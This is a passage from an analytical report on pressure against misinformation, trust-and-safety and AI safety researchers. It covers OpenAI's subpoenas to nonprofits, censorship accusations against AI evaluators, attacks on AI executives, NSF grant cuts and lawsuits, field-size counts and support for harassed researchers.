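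The demand for correspondence about SB 53 is the hardest to defend. Kwon says OpenAI never opposed the bill and only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. Calvin says the company asked the governor to waive all of the bill's requirements for any developer that does evaluation work with the federal government. Kwon himself says OpenAI was one of the few developers doing such work, so the change Calvin describes would have exempted it. OpenAI therefore had an obvious interest, unrelated to Musk, in reading its opponents' correspondence about the bill.

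Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He accepted that Musk was out to get the company and that OpenAI had a proper role in debates about regulation. He also said he might be risking his whole career by speaking out. thezvi considers it reasonable for companies to expect discretion from their staff, but if a senior employee thinks mildly criticising a legal tactic could harm his career, more junior colleagues who agree with him are unlikely to say so publicly.

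Timothy Lee, a journalist who says he has not seen a company behave this way in 20 years of covering such cases, suggested that OpenAI may simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought Lee's description of the company's tactics as "scorched earth" was extremely hyperbolic. Lee's explanation fits how lawyers often work, but it fits less well with Kwon's response. An executive who discovers that his lawyers have overreached would normally narrow the demand, but Kwon defended it.

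### How the demands ended

The demands seem to have lapsed without a ruling on whether they were proper. Calvin's side sent OpenAI an objection explaining why he would not hand over private communications, and he says the company never replied. Kwon says that Encode's lawyers denied having some of the documents and refused to produce others, that the exchanges were civil, and that "discovery is now closed". By both accounts, OpenAI did not get most of what it asked for. Johnston also avoided producing everything, at least until October 2025.

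In August 2025, a judge who had let OpenAI investigate Musk's attempt to buy the company said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope" of what OpenAI was trying to obtain. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge blocked further discovery about the bid, and about any part Meta and Zuckerberg had played in it, until later in the case. One of the nine requests to Encode was about bids for OpenAI, and two others mentioned Meta or Zuckerberg. The ruling was not about the nonprofits, but it made those requests harder to justify.

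OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late (Fortune, 2026). SB 53 became law and the restructuring went ahead, so neither the subpoenas nor the critics' campaigns appear to have decided anything important.

OpenAI's request gets a mixed result on the four questions proposed earlier for telling scrutiny from harassment. Its stated purpose was legitimate, because a company that has accused someone of harassing it may look for evidence that he used intermediaries. But the request was too broad. Asking only for Musk's donations to Encode would have shown whether he funded it without revealing every other donor. The Supreme Court recognised in the First Choice case that a state's demand for donors' names can deter donors. OpenAI is a private company, but donors who fear exposure have little reason to care whether a state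 or a company is asking.

The people OpenAI served held senior posts, Calvin as Encode's general counsel and Johnston as head of his organisation, but Encode had three employees and Johnston's organisation had one. The documents OpenAI wanted would have exposed former OpenAI staff and the signatories of an open letter, none of whom had joined the lawsuit. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the approach might suit litigation between giant companies but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

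The fourth question is whether the process produced findings that others can check. OpenAI's web page setting out its case against Musk accuses him of running a smear campaign through intermediaries and of coordinating with Zuckerberg. It does not mention the nonprofits, although it would be the natural place to show that Musk had paid any of them. The omission is limited evidence that he had not, because the groups refused many of the requests and Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

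The requests about Musk look like ordinary litigation, but the demands for all funders and for everything about SB 53 look like pressure on critics. OpenAI's messages with its lawyers could settle whether anyone at the company intended that pressure, but they are almost certainly confidential. The burden on the recipients would have been much the same with or without that intent.

### The "censorship" charge reaches AI safety

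People who test AI systems now face the accusation previously made against disinformation researchers, that they are running a censorship scheme. In September 2026, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* argued that AI safety was developing in the same way as what it calls the censorship industry. The foundation's founder, Mike Benz, made a claim about censored tweets that contributed to the Twitter Files.

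The article's case combines statements that anyone can check with conclusions that depend on how one reads them.

| Statement that outsiders can check | What the foundation infers |
|---|---|
| Aviv Ovadya, a researcher, proposed limits on Donald Trump's Facebook account in 2021 | He lobbied for political censorship |
| OpenAI named him in May 2023 to a committee for a programme on public input into AI rules | People who governed speech on social media are now shaping what AI systems say |
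| The chief executive of METR, which tests AI models, has argued for open borders | METR is partisan, despite presenting itself as neutral |
| METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government | Evaluators are using government ties to become overseers of AI |
| Some investors in AI laboratories also fund organisations that assess them | Companies, safety groups and subsidised journalists reinforce one another's alarm |

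Ovadya's submission to Facebook's Oversight Board described options such as delaying Trump's posts by seven days, limiting how often he could post, and switching off comments and recommendations. Under one idea, people might have had to watch instructional material and answer questions before seeing posts that broke the rules. Someone who dislikes experts standing between a politician and the public has good reason to object to that. But Facebook had already suspended Trump when Ovadya wrote, and the foundation itself describes his options as alternatives to restoring or banning the account. Most of them would have let Trump post again under conditions, so "lobbied for censorship" describes only part of the proposal.

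The OpenAI programme also complicates the foundation's argument. It offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI, including how assistants should treat public figures and disputed viewpoints. The foundation is right that such rules affect what millions of people read, but it also objects to the power of unelected intermediaries, and consulting the public is at least an attempt to reduce that power. A sceptic could fairly reply that whoever designs a public consultation controls much of its outcome.

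The case against METR depends much more on association. METR is a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could do dangerous things, such as carry out long tasks without human control. An executive's opinion about immigration has no obvious bearing on that work. RAND's federal funding is also documented, but government contracts do not make an organisation an arm of the government, and much of RAND's work is for the military. To show censorship, the foundation needs evidence that evaluators would judge a model's political answers, or that officials would use safety tests as a pretext for blocking models whose answers they disliked.

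A better version of the argument concerns power. The foundation reports growing pressure for federal rules that would place outside evaluators inside leading AI companies. Platforms could ignore the Election Integrity Partnership's reports, but a company could not ignore an evaluator whose approval the law required. If the definition of a safe model grew to include misinformation, the evaluator would have more influence over lawful speech than the Partnership had. Constitutional limits would also apply more directly, because the government would be giving the orders. People who support mandatory testing should say which subjects the tests may not cover. The conflicts of interest that the foundation lists deserve an answer even from readers who reject the rest of its argument.

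Publishing this article was not harassment, because it is one critical piece by an advocacy group and much of it is about public roles and public money. But the detail about the chief executive's views on borders is aimed more at the person than at the testing, and several earlier campaigns began the same way. In Starbird's case, the harm came only after influential people and politicians took up the accusation. The article is less than three months old, so it is too early to tell whether the same will happen here. A change in the House leadership in January 2027 makes a congressional inquiry on these lines less likely, but federal agencies could still adopt the argument. Under the suspended visa policy, noncitizens who test AI models would have had particular reason to worry if officials had accepted that such testing was censorship.

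### Violence and threats in 2026

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The accused, a man from Texas who had written about the risk AI poses to humanity, has pleaded not guilty. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that in June police were investigating whether he had help, because a young woman had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. In July ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the court had scheduled his preliminary hearing and that more details about his mental health had emerged. No trial has tested the evidence, so his motive is not established.

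In a separate case, Anthropic told San Francisco police about a man who had written to its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man told the *San Francisco Standard* that he had not been serious. Anthropic would not show the police the messages, citing its own policy. Boguslaw, who covered the case for the *American Prospect*, objects that the company reported someone for what he typed and then withheld the evidence. Withholding the messages gave the user some privacy, but it also left the police unable to judge whether the threat was real.

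Both cases concerned chief executives rather than safety staff. An attacker who blames a company for endangering humanity would be more likely to target its leader than the employees trying to make its products safer. Those employees still work in the same buildings, and the guards there are sometimes unhappy with their pay. In 2026, security guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike over stalled pay negotiations, and Anthropic advised its staff to work from home.

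Researchers who study AI's social effects have had a different experience, with abuse following a public dispute. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, was co-leading Google's ethical AI team in December 2020 when she clashed with the company over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Strangers then abused her online for months. Google's decision was separate from the abuse, but the dispute made her a public figure just as she lost any protection an employer might have given her, much as happened to Yoel Roth after he left Twitter. She stayed in the field and founded an independent research institute a year later. Her case does not show how many less prominent people chose quieter subjects after watching it.

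### Peaceful critics and company security

Most people who warn that AI could be catastrophic are trying to persuade voters, lawmakers or the companies themselves. An attack by someone who had expressed similar fears harms them in a way they cannot easily prevent, because opponents can place the accused's writings next to a published warning and suggest that one led to the other. The serious version of this objection is that telling people a company is about to kill everyone will eventually persuade somebody that violence is justified. But the same could be said of strong language about abortion, war or climate change, and American law does not treat a warning as incitement unless the speaker means to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Researchers can reasonably avoid language that presents named individuals as murderers, but they cannot be expected to hide findings about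 risk because a stranger might misuse them.

Company security departments may also affect peaceful critics. Boguslaw describes how Anthropic monitors protests and activists, drawing on a podcast interview, a job advertisement and a statement to the *Wall Street Journal*. He reports that the company did not answer his request for comment. In the podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, recalled a trip on which an executive was due to leave meetings just as a protest began. Samdesk, which sells alerts about unfolding events, gave about an hour's warning that the organisers had moved the start time. Anthropic then sent the executive by another route to a hotel's service entrance.

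This is ordinary caution. Organisers announce protests so that people will come, and avoiding a crowd does not stop anyone from demonstrating. The podcast is from 2025, so the attack on Altman's home cannot be why the monitoring began, although it may have made the company take the monitoring more seriously.

Other parts of Anthropic's account are more concerning. The company told the *Journal* in July 2026 that it follows worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", and the newspaper reported that Anthropic had been tracking several people before it reported them to the police. Its job advertisement for a specialist lists activism among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime. Anthropic's security programme manager described a goal of moving from reacting to predicting.

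The evidence shows that Anthropic keeps records on people it considers potentially dangerous and watches for protests. Boguslaw calls this "pre-crime" policing and a plan to surveil dissent, but the evidence does not show that the company keeps files on critics who have threatened nobody. Peaceful activists have no public way to find out whether it does. A short public statement of what puts someone on the list, how long the company keeps a record, and whether lawful protest alone can be enough would answer most of the concern without helping an attacker.

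The consequences of being on such a list could also grow. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, has urged the Trump administration to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a category that includes water and electricity. Boguslaw fears that AI companies would then receive more intelligence from federal agencies and have more influence over whom those agencies regard as extremists. This is a prediction, and the designation would also help protect against sabotage. But a company's private judgement that someone is a risk would matter far more if federal investigators routinely acted on it.

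## Counts across the field: publications, grants and hiring

Measuring whether the field as a whole shrank requires counting grants, papers and jobs. The most reliable counts are of US federal grants, because the government publishes its awards and in 2025 gave its reasons for ending some of them.

### The National Science Foundation's cuts

On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order accusing the previous administration of censoring Americans under the guise of fighting misinformation. On 18 April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government agency that funds research across the sciences, published new priorities in line with the order (NSF, 2025). It said it would not support research "with the goal of combating" misinformation, disinformation or "malinformation" (true information used misleadingly) that could be used to infringe on free speech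 and advance "a preferred narrative". Congressional investigators had already made much the same accusation of censorship against the election researchers, and the NSF's guidance made it a reason to refuse funding.

Read literally, the rule still allows research limited to how false claims spread. But the same guidance lists misinformation, without that qualification, among the subjects of grants the NSF had ended. The NSF also refused to hear appeals, reasoning that researchers had nothing to dispute because it had not accused anyone of breaking the terms of a grant.

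An elected government may fairly decide that taxpayers should not pay for work it regards as a step towards censorship. That is a better reason to reject new proposals than to stop projects after researchers have hired staff and collected part of their data. Bainbridge (2025), in *Misinformation Research at the National Science Foundation*, contacted a few leaders of cancelled projects, who told him that the agency had not explained what was wrong with their projects.

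The NSF's first wave of cuts ended about 430 grants worth $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). The Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, reported 402 grants worth $233 million. Fewer than two dozen of the grants combined dealt with disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled equipment or cybersecurity scholarships. Many more concerned efforts to bring under-represented groups into science.

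By 23 May the NSF's public list had grown to 1,752 cancelled grants. Bainbridge searched the abstracts of NSF grants and found 314 that mentioned "misinformation" (263) or "disinformation" (73), including 22 that mentioned both. The NSF had cancelled 68 of the 314. Those 68 grants were only about 4% of all the cancellations.

The cuts look much heavier as a share of the field's active grants. At most 122 of the other 246 grants could still have been running, because the rest had already finished. On those figures the NSF cancelled at least 68 of 190 active grants, or more than a third. The search both overcounts and undercounts, because some abstracts mention misinformation only in passing and some projects on content moderation never use the word.

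Nobody has published a total value for the 68 grants. Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks cancelled science grants, listed 1,552 cancelled NSF grants with about $860 million unspent as of 29 August 2025, according to Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations*. That is an average of about $554,000 per grant. If the 68 misinformation grants were typical, together they had roughly $38 million left to spend.

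The reported unspent value of the NSF's terminated grants rose from $692.96 million in March 2026 (Grant Witness, *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026*, 2026) to $762.46 million in June (Scott, *NSF grant data update*, 2026). Most of the increase probably came from a change of method, since Scott had begun fixing each grant's unspent amount at its value when the NSF first disrupted it. The NSF had also ended more grants in between, but the 19 that Grant Witness (2026) counted in April and May would have needed to average about $3.7 million each to account for the whole increase.

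These totals also miss some of the harm. Indefinite suspensions do not appear in public grant records, and the NSF has not updated its own list since June 2025. The agency also returns proposals that conflict with its priorities without finishing the review, and there is no public list of them. Over several years, the projects that never start could matter more than the 68 that stopped.

### What the courts restored

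Six researchers at the University of California sued over the cuts in June 2025. On 23 June Judge Rita Lin ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to the university's researchers, and within a week the NSF had reinstated 114 awards at 45 institutions. Her order protected researchers who had received a form letter with no explanation specific to their grant, and those who had lost grants because of Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes.

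In December 2025 an appeals court let the government resume withholding money from the form-letter group, according to Bloomberg Government's *9th Cir. Narrows Injunction Over UC Grants* (2025). The Ninth Circuit confirmed the split between the form-letter and DEI groups in May, in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026). The court held that complaints about unexplained letters are essentially contract disputes, which probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. It upheld the order for the DEI group because the agencies had picked out individual grants for the viewpoints they seemed to express, which probably violates the First Amendment. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, without an opinion or a recorded dissent, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026).

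Reports of how much money was at stake vary widely. Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration’s appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026) gives $150 million, Feldesman's *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants* (2026) gives about $324 million, and LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) gives roughly a billion. The figures probably cover different sets of agencies. Before the case reached the Supreme Court, the researchers had settled their claims over environmental grants and added plaintiffs who lost money from other agencies. None of the figures shows how much went to misinformation research.

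That share is probably small, because the ruling does little for people who lost misinformation grants. The Ninth Circuit lists eight executive orders behind the terminations, and Trump's order on censorship is not one of them. A Californian researcher whose misinformation grant was terminated by form letter is therefore in the group that lost in court, unless the agency also objected to diversity-related work in the project. Researchers outside California were not part of the case.

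The court's reasoning could still help them in a new suit. The NSF refuses to fund research that aims to combat misinformation, but its wording would allow a study of how efforts to combat misinformation suppress lawful speech. That looks like a preference for one side of a debate. The Solicitor General, D. John Sauer, argued in the government's appeal that choosing what to subsidise "abridges no one's speech" and that "the First Amendment is not a ratchet", meaning that the government need not keep paying for a project once it has started. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal, which does not settle whether he is right.

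### Publications

Publication counts depend heavily on the search term. *Mapping the scholarly literature on the infodemic using topic modelling* (2026) covers 852 articles published between 2020 and 2024 about the "infodemic", the flood of true and false information that accompanied COVID-19. The number of articles rose sharply during the pandemic, peaked in 2022 and then fell markedly, as did their citation impact.

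The timing does not support reading this as evidence that harassment shrank the field. A study often takes a year or two to go from idea to journal, so most papers published in 2023 were started before the House inquiry began that January. The word was also tied to the pandemic, and people had less reason to use it once the emergency ended. Citations take years to build up, so recent work can look less influential than it will turn out to be.

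Technical research on misinformation is a large field. In March 2026, Ab Rahman, Ahmad Nazri and Yaakub searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work on software that detects false claims using Transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots. They found 3,637 records, as reported in *A Bibliometric Mapping of Transformer-Based Misinformation Detection* (2026). A single total cannot show a trend, but growth in a field this large could hide a decline in other work. If engineers around the world published more papers on detection every year while American social scientists stopped studying election rumours, a count of all papers on misinformation could still rise.

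Searches for "misinformation" also return unrelated studies of eyewitnesses, because psychologists have long used the word for misleading details that distort a witness's memory.

A better baseline may be the NSF's public archive of papers from research it funded. In August 2025 Bainbridge found 303 publications there containing the word "misinformation", the earliest from 2011. The grants behind such papers totaled about $228 million, though he warns that misinformation was only a minor topic in several. Anyone could repeat his search in 2028, when papers from the cancelled projects should be noticeably missing.

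### Jobs, layoffs and newcomers

Staff are harder to count than papers. Shulruff and Menking point out that trust and safety work requires no licence or particular degree, and that people who do it have many job titles. Most of them are not content moderators. A count of job advertisements would depend on the titles searched, and a company could appear to have cut safety staff when it had only moved them into a legal or engineering department.

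X supplied one of the few figures with a clear baseline. It told Australia's online safety regulator, which published the answers in January 2024, that its trust and safety staff worldwide fell by 30% between Musk's purchase in October 2022 and May 2023, and that the number of engineers working on trust and safety fell by 80%. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that he had cut the whole company from just under 8,000 people to about 1,500, also a fall of about 80%. On these numbers, the number of safety engineers fell at about the same rate as total staff, so the figures are better evidence of cost cutting than of a campaign against safety work in particular.

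Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes rolling layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft and other platforms but gives no numbers. Technology firms were cutting staff in many departments at the time, so a useful count would compare layoffs in safety teams with layoffs in the rest of each company. Companies have this information but seldom publish it.

There is even less evidence about newcomers. All 47 of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees had at least three years of experience, but the two researchers were recruiting for a history of the profession, through events and referrals, which favours veterans. They report that people now enter the work more deliberately than in its early years, when many entered by accident, and that universities have begun to invest in courses.

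The same problem applies to closures of research centres. Stanford's decision to end its rapid election research is well documented, but one case doesn't establish a closure rate. Calculating one would require listing the centres that existed in 2020 and checking what became of each, including those that changed their names or dropped a subject without closing.

### Why trust and safety leaders stayed silent

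Meta and other companies loosened their rules on hate speech and misinformation in 2025. By July, Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, had waited more than six months for a single leader in trust and safety to resign or object publicly. That month he went to TrustCon, the profession's annual conference, where he found panels on age checks and on apps that make fake nude images, but no public discussion of the loosened rules.

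People there told him they feared for their safety because of the threats they already received, feared losing their jobs, and had never expected much of their employers. Charlotte Willner, who runs the profession's association, said the point of the industry was that "nobody is supposed to see you".

His article provoked dozens of replies, which he summarised in Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025). Some readers agreed with him, but others were angry that he had blamed employees for their executives' decisions. Several said the larger fear was that no other company would hire them if they spoke out, since the industry was contracting and the biggest platforms had all moved in the same direction. Some thought a public protest would change nothing. Chris Roberts, a trust and safety leader, argued that the work can succeed only behind the scenes. Several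 readers mentioned the threats Yoel Roth faced after he left Twitter.

Not all of these reasons are evidence of harassment. Employees in any shrinking industry worry about being hired again, and a person who believes that quiet persuasion works better than an open letter may not be afraid. The respondents chose to write to a journalist, many of them anonymously, so their answers can't show how common each reason is. Fear of threats probably matters most when combined with the other reasons. Someone might accept some danger to change a company's policy, but is unlikely to do so for a protest they expect to fail.

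The replies also suggest that the work shifted to other areas more than it disappeared. Many people told Newton that their daily jobs were mostly the same, and that new laws had pushed their companies to take child safety more seriously. Newton thinks the European Union's Digital Services Act helped turn an idealistic profession into a box-ticking legal department. One worker at a large platform disagreed, saying the law's effect was to "raise the floor". Stanford similarly kept its child safety research and dropped its elections research. A count of all trust and safety staff would miss this change, because the same number of people would be doing less of the politically contested work.

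### Several causes at once

The main pressures on the field began within about three years of one another, and most of them would reduce the number of papers or jobs. We can't separate their effects from totals alone, but each pressure should produce a somewhat different pattern.

| Pressure | When it began | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| End of the pandemic | 2022 | Fewer papers on health misinformation everywhere, including countries without hostile inquiries |
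| Platform layoffs | Late 2022 | Cuts across whole companies; safety teams cut more deeply only if they were a target |
| Congressional inquiries and lawsuits | Mostly 2023 | A fall concentrated in American work on elections and platform moderation |
| Loss of free platform data | 2023 | Fewer studies using Twitter data on any subject, including uncontroversial ones |
| Federal grant cuts | April 2025 | A fall in American papers from about 2026, mainly among people who depended on the NSF |

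These patterns overlap. In the summer of 2025 the government suspended $584 million in research grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, over allegations that included antisemitism and affirmative action. A court restored most of the money within weeks, but a misinformation researcher there could have lost a grant that summer for reasons unrelated to their research topic. Inquiries may also have made foundations more cautious, so a loss that looks financial may have started as political pressure.

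### A worked example

A standard way to separate causes is a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares the change in the group that came under pressure with the change in a similar group that did not. All the figures here are invented. Suppose American researchers published 1,000 papers a year on misinformation in 2021 and 2022, and 900 a year in 2024 and 2025. The comparison leaves out 2023 because the inquiries began that year. The comparison topic is online scams, which researchers study with similar data and methods but much less political controversy.

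| Papers a year (invented) | 2021–22 | 2024–25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Online scams | 500 | 550 | +10% |
| Misinformation, if it had grown like scams | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |

The estimated loss is 1,100 − 900 = 200 papers a year, twice the fall in the raw count. Using changes in the number of papers instead of percentages gives (900 − 1,000) − (550 − 500) = −150, an estimated loss of 150 papers a year. Percentages make more sense here because one topic is twice the size of the other, but a careful study would report both estimates.

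The 200 papers reflect everything that affected misinformation research but not scam research after 2022, including subpoenas, threats, nervous funders and any loss of public interest in the subject. The figure excludes harm that affected both topics equally, such as the loss of free Twitter data.

The method assumes that both topics would have grown at the same rate without the hostility (the parallel trends assumption). The pandemic is the most obvious reason to doubt it. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 earlier papers were about COVID-19, and that this number would have dropped to 100 after the emergency regardless of what Congress did. The other misinformation papers would then have risen from 700 to 800, or 14%, faster than scam papers grew. The estimated loss of 200 papers would disappear, even if all the researchers who reported fear were telling the truth.

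The comparison can also go wrong if researchers move between the two topics. Suppose 40 of the 550 scam papers came from researchers who had stopped studying misinformation. Without those papers, scam research would have grown by only 2%, the expected number of misinformation papers would be 1,020, and the estimated loss would be 120. Counting them as growth in the comparison group exaggerates the estimated loss.

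A researcher could account for the pandemic by leaving out health papers, and for authors' movement by tracking them individually. Choosing when the later period starts is harder. If it starts too soon, it mostly contains work that began before the inquiries. If it starts late enough to allow for publishing delays, it also includes the effects of the NSF's cuts.

### Delays, new labels and the growth of AI safety

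Continued publication on misinformation is weak evidence that the alarm is exaggerated, because papers appear long after the projects behind them begin. Papers published in 2025 mostly came from projects that began in 2023 or 2024, before the NSF changed its rules, and a project that lost its grant in April 2025 may still have had enough finished material for another year or two of papers.

Relabelling is a better reason to doubt the counts. Several CITR members described in its lawsuit had begun to present the same work in more neutral terms, and a keyword count would record that as a loss even though the research continued. The grant cuts gave others a reason to do the same. The Californian researchers say agencies chose which grants to end by searching for particular terms, while the government says it ended grants that no longer fitted its priorities. The NSF says it has no list of words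 to avoid. Applicants who don't believe this will still remove words they think are risky, which will make searches like Bainbridge's less accurate every year.

One solution is to track researchers instead of keywords, by reading what everyone who published on misinformation between 2020 and 2022 has published since. Those who use the same methods on the same kind of data under a new name have relabelled their work, while those who now study consumer behaviour, for example, have left the field. About a fifth of American academics in the Ithaka S+R survey said they had left at least some topics because of state policy.

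AI safety is the clearest example of growth. Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. His figures depend on judgements about which organisations count, but a near tripling is too large to be only a matter of definition, so hostility evidently did not prevent the field from growing.

However, most of that growth came before the hostility. OpenAI served its subpoenas in August 2025, and the accusation that AI testing is a form of censorship became prominent later. AI safety also had money from AI companies and private donors, and the NSF guidance that rules out work to combat misinformation lists AI among the administration's priorities. A field with that much support can probably withstand pressure that would close a small election project. Some of the newcomers may have come from disinformation research or platform safety teams,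 in which case part of AI safety's growth would reflect losses in those fields.

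## Records of use: which protections have worked

Records of how protections were used can show whether help reached the people who needed it, which counts of papers and jobs cannot. Few such records exist, because organisations usually publish what they offer but seldom how many people used it or what happened to them afterwards.

### Help from universities and helplines

One of the few usable counts comes from the Netherlands, where universities and research institutes took security measures for 59 people in a year because of hate and threats, according to *Universities*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine, Cursor. The measures were one-off for 45 people and lasting for 14. Institutions took contact details offline, filtered abuse out of email, moved people to other locations, put card checks on some buildings, and helped staff file police reports.

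The 59 include only people whose employers knew about the threats. The Dutch website WetenschapVeilig, which opened in November 2022, puts threatened researchers in touch with the right people at their own institution. A few dozen had used it by December 2023, which the universities called the "tip of the iceberg". According to a Dutch government document, a minister promised to give parliament a plan in 2026 for making the service permanent.

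Scicomm-Support, a German telephone helpline for threatened researchers, opened in the summer of 2023. About thirty volunteers, mostly from university press offices, staff it, according to Universitetsläraren's *Emergency helpline assists threatened researchers in German-speaking countries* (2024). They start by working out what has happened and how the caller might respond. A law firm takes the cases that need one, and callers can also get psychological support. One of the organisers said in March 2024 that someone contacted them every week. The line is open from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day, and the German parliament now helps to fund it (Wandt and Küter, *Scicomm-Support*, 2026).

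The helpline is free and independent of any university, and callers can stay anonymous. This matters to people who don't trust their employer. *When scientists are targeted, what helps?* (Henschel, 2025) describes a Berlin workshop where some participants thought institutions tolerated harassment by people who brought in funding.

A procedure for handling threats seems to matter as well as goodwill. Elisabeth Tuider, a sociologist at the University of Kassel, received murder and rape threats two years after she published a book on sex education. She told Universitetsläraren that her university supported her well but was somewhat helpless because it had no procedure for such cases.

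*How Universities Can Better Address Online Harassment* (2025), from CSDI, a research centre at the University of British Columbia, found that Canadian university policies concentrate on physical safety and on punishing offenders inside the university, although much of the abuse comes from strangers. Universities often have useful services, such as campus security, counselling and lawyers, but the departments work separately, and researchers often don't know whom to ask.

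### Guidance since 2023

Rebekah Tromble, who later gave a declaration in the CITR case, started the Researcher Support Consortium with Kathleen Searles, a political scientist at the University of South Carolina. Tromble had received death and rape threats over a study of Twitter that the company funded but did not direct. She moved her office, and police patrolled outside her home, according to Inside Higher Ed.

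The Consortium launched in Washington in September 2024, at an event Iyer (2024) reported on in *Protecting Researchers from Harassment is Critical to Preserve Academic Freedom*. In its toolkit for institutions, the Consortium advises universities to create a form for reporting outside harassment and to set up a support team before any harassment occurs, with people from IT, communications and other departments. It also wants universities to consult the targeted researcher about the response.

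Other guidance is largely consistent with this. *Guidance for research organisations supporting researchers facing online harassment* (2025), from New Zealand's Science Media Centre, proposes that a single specialist meet the researcher as soon as possible and make a plan with them. CSDI adds an emergency fund and suggests covering outside collaborators and freelancers, whom university policies often leave out. Library Freedom Project's *Anti-doxxing and anti-harassment* (2025) also addresses colleagues and other allies, and advises on when to involve campus police.

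The guides differ about ignoring abuse. Wandt and Küter list it as one possible strategy, while the Science Media Centre (2025) warns institutions against telling people to "ignore the trolls", because the advice can imply that they brought the abuse on themselves. Both can be right, since ignoring abuse is a reasonable choice for a target, but telling someone to ignore it is a poor response from an employer they have asked for help.

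It is much harder to find out who follows the advice. Searches found no list of universities that had adopted the Consortium's toolkit. A University of Washington handout recommends the Consortium to researchers, which falls short of creating a support team. The University of Chicago has an online harassment response group and a portal for reporting incidents, and the University of Massachusetts Amherst has its own crisis toolkit, but neither university is known to have copied the Consortium's toolkit. If universities published how many reports they received each year and how long they took to respond, outsiders could judge whether the guidance had changed anything.

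### Lawyers and the money to pay them

Stanford's defence of its Internet Observatory is the largest documented case of an employer paying for researchers' legal defence, and it succeeded in court. Stanford also filed a brief in *Murthy* in December 2023, arguing that researchers do not become part of the government by communicating with it about their work, according to the university's *Stanford files amicus brief in Murthy v. Missouri*. The brief is a partial exception to DiResta's complaint that the university would not defend the work publicly, although few people outside the courts read such briefs.

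A legal defence can also require researchers to stay silent. According to DiResta, Judge Doughty's 2023 opinion attributed to her, four times, a damaging remark she had never made. She did not feel free to correct him publicly because her own case was before him. The defendants eventually won, but the election programme had closed two years earlier.

Researchers whose employers won't pay for legal help can turn to several organizations, though most offer only a little. After the House subpoenas and X's lawsuit against CCDH, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University began advising platform researchers who received demands for records or testimony. It hired a lawyer who had recently worked for the House of Representatives, and it refers people who need longer help to private firms, according to the institute's *Knight Institute to Provide New Legal Support to Researchers Studying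 Online Platforms*. FIRE, a free speech group, offers researchers at public universities 40 hours of a lawyer's time. The American Sunlight Project, which employs the HIIG report's author, runs a referral network but does not guarantee help.

Foundations set up a fund at The Miami Foundation for the costs that advice alone doesn't cover. Two of its grants are public. Ford Foundation's *The Miami Foundation* (2023) records $150,000 through April 2027, and Hewlett Foundation's *The Miami Foundation* (2023) records another $150,000 for a 24-month term that has ended. The Knight and MacArthur foundations also agreed to contribute. At Media Matters' average spending of $750,000 a month, the Ford and Hewlett money would last 12 days. It would cover much more of the cost of responding to an ordinary subpoena, and a few hours of early advice may prevent an expensive mistake, but a fund of this size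 could not pay for a small nonprofit's defense in a lawsuit like X's.

The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund provides free lawyers, who work alongside an employer's lawyers or defend scientists who are on their own. It also raises money for defences, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars (Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, *Legal Services*). Climate scientists faced hostile legal demands long before disinformation researchers did, so their field has had more time to build permanent legal support.

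Outside lawyers have been most successful when they sued first. The Knight Institute and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on CITR's behalf over the visa policy on 9 March 2026, according to Protect Democracy's *Protecting online safety research and advocacy from government censorship* (2026), and won the stay just over four months later. Media Matters got an order against the FTC about three months after receiving the agency's demand. The defendants in *Hines* waited 38 months for a dismissal. The comparison is imperfect because CITR and Media Matters won temporary orders, while *Hines* ended with a final ruling. Still, an early temporary order can help a researcher's work more than a final victory after the staff have left.

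Lawyers can do little when a company closes a researcher's account. The Knight Institute represented the New York University researchers Edelson and McCoy, but Facebook still closed their accounts, which it could do without a court's permission.

### Anti-SLAPP laws and Europe's proposals

Under California's anti-SLAPP law, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has at least some merit, and the exchange of evidence usually stops while the judge decides. A defendant who wins can recover legal fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer.

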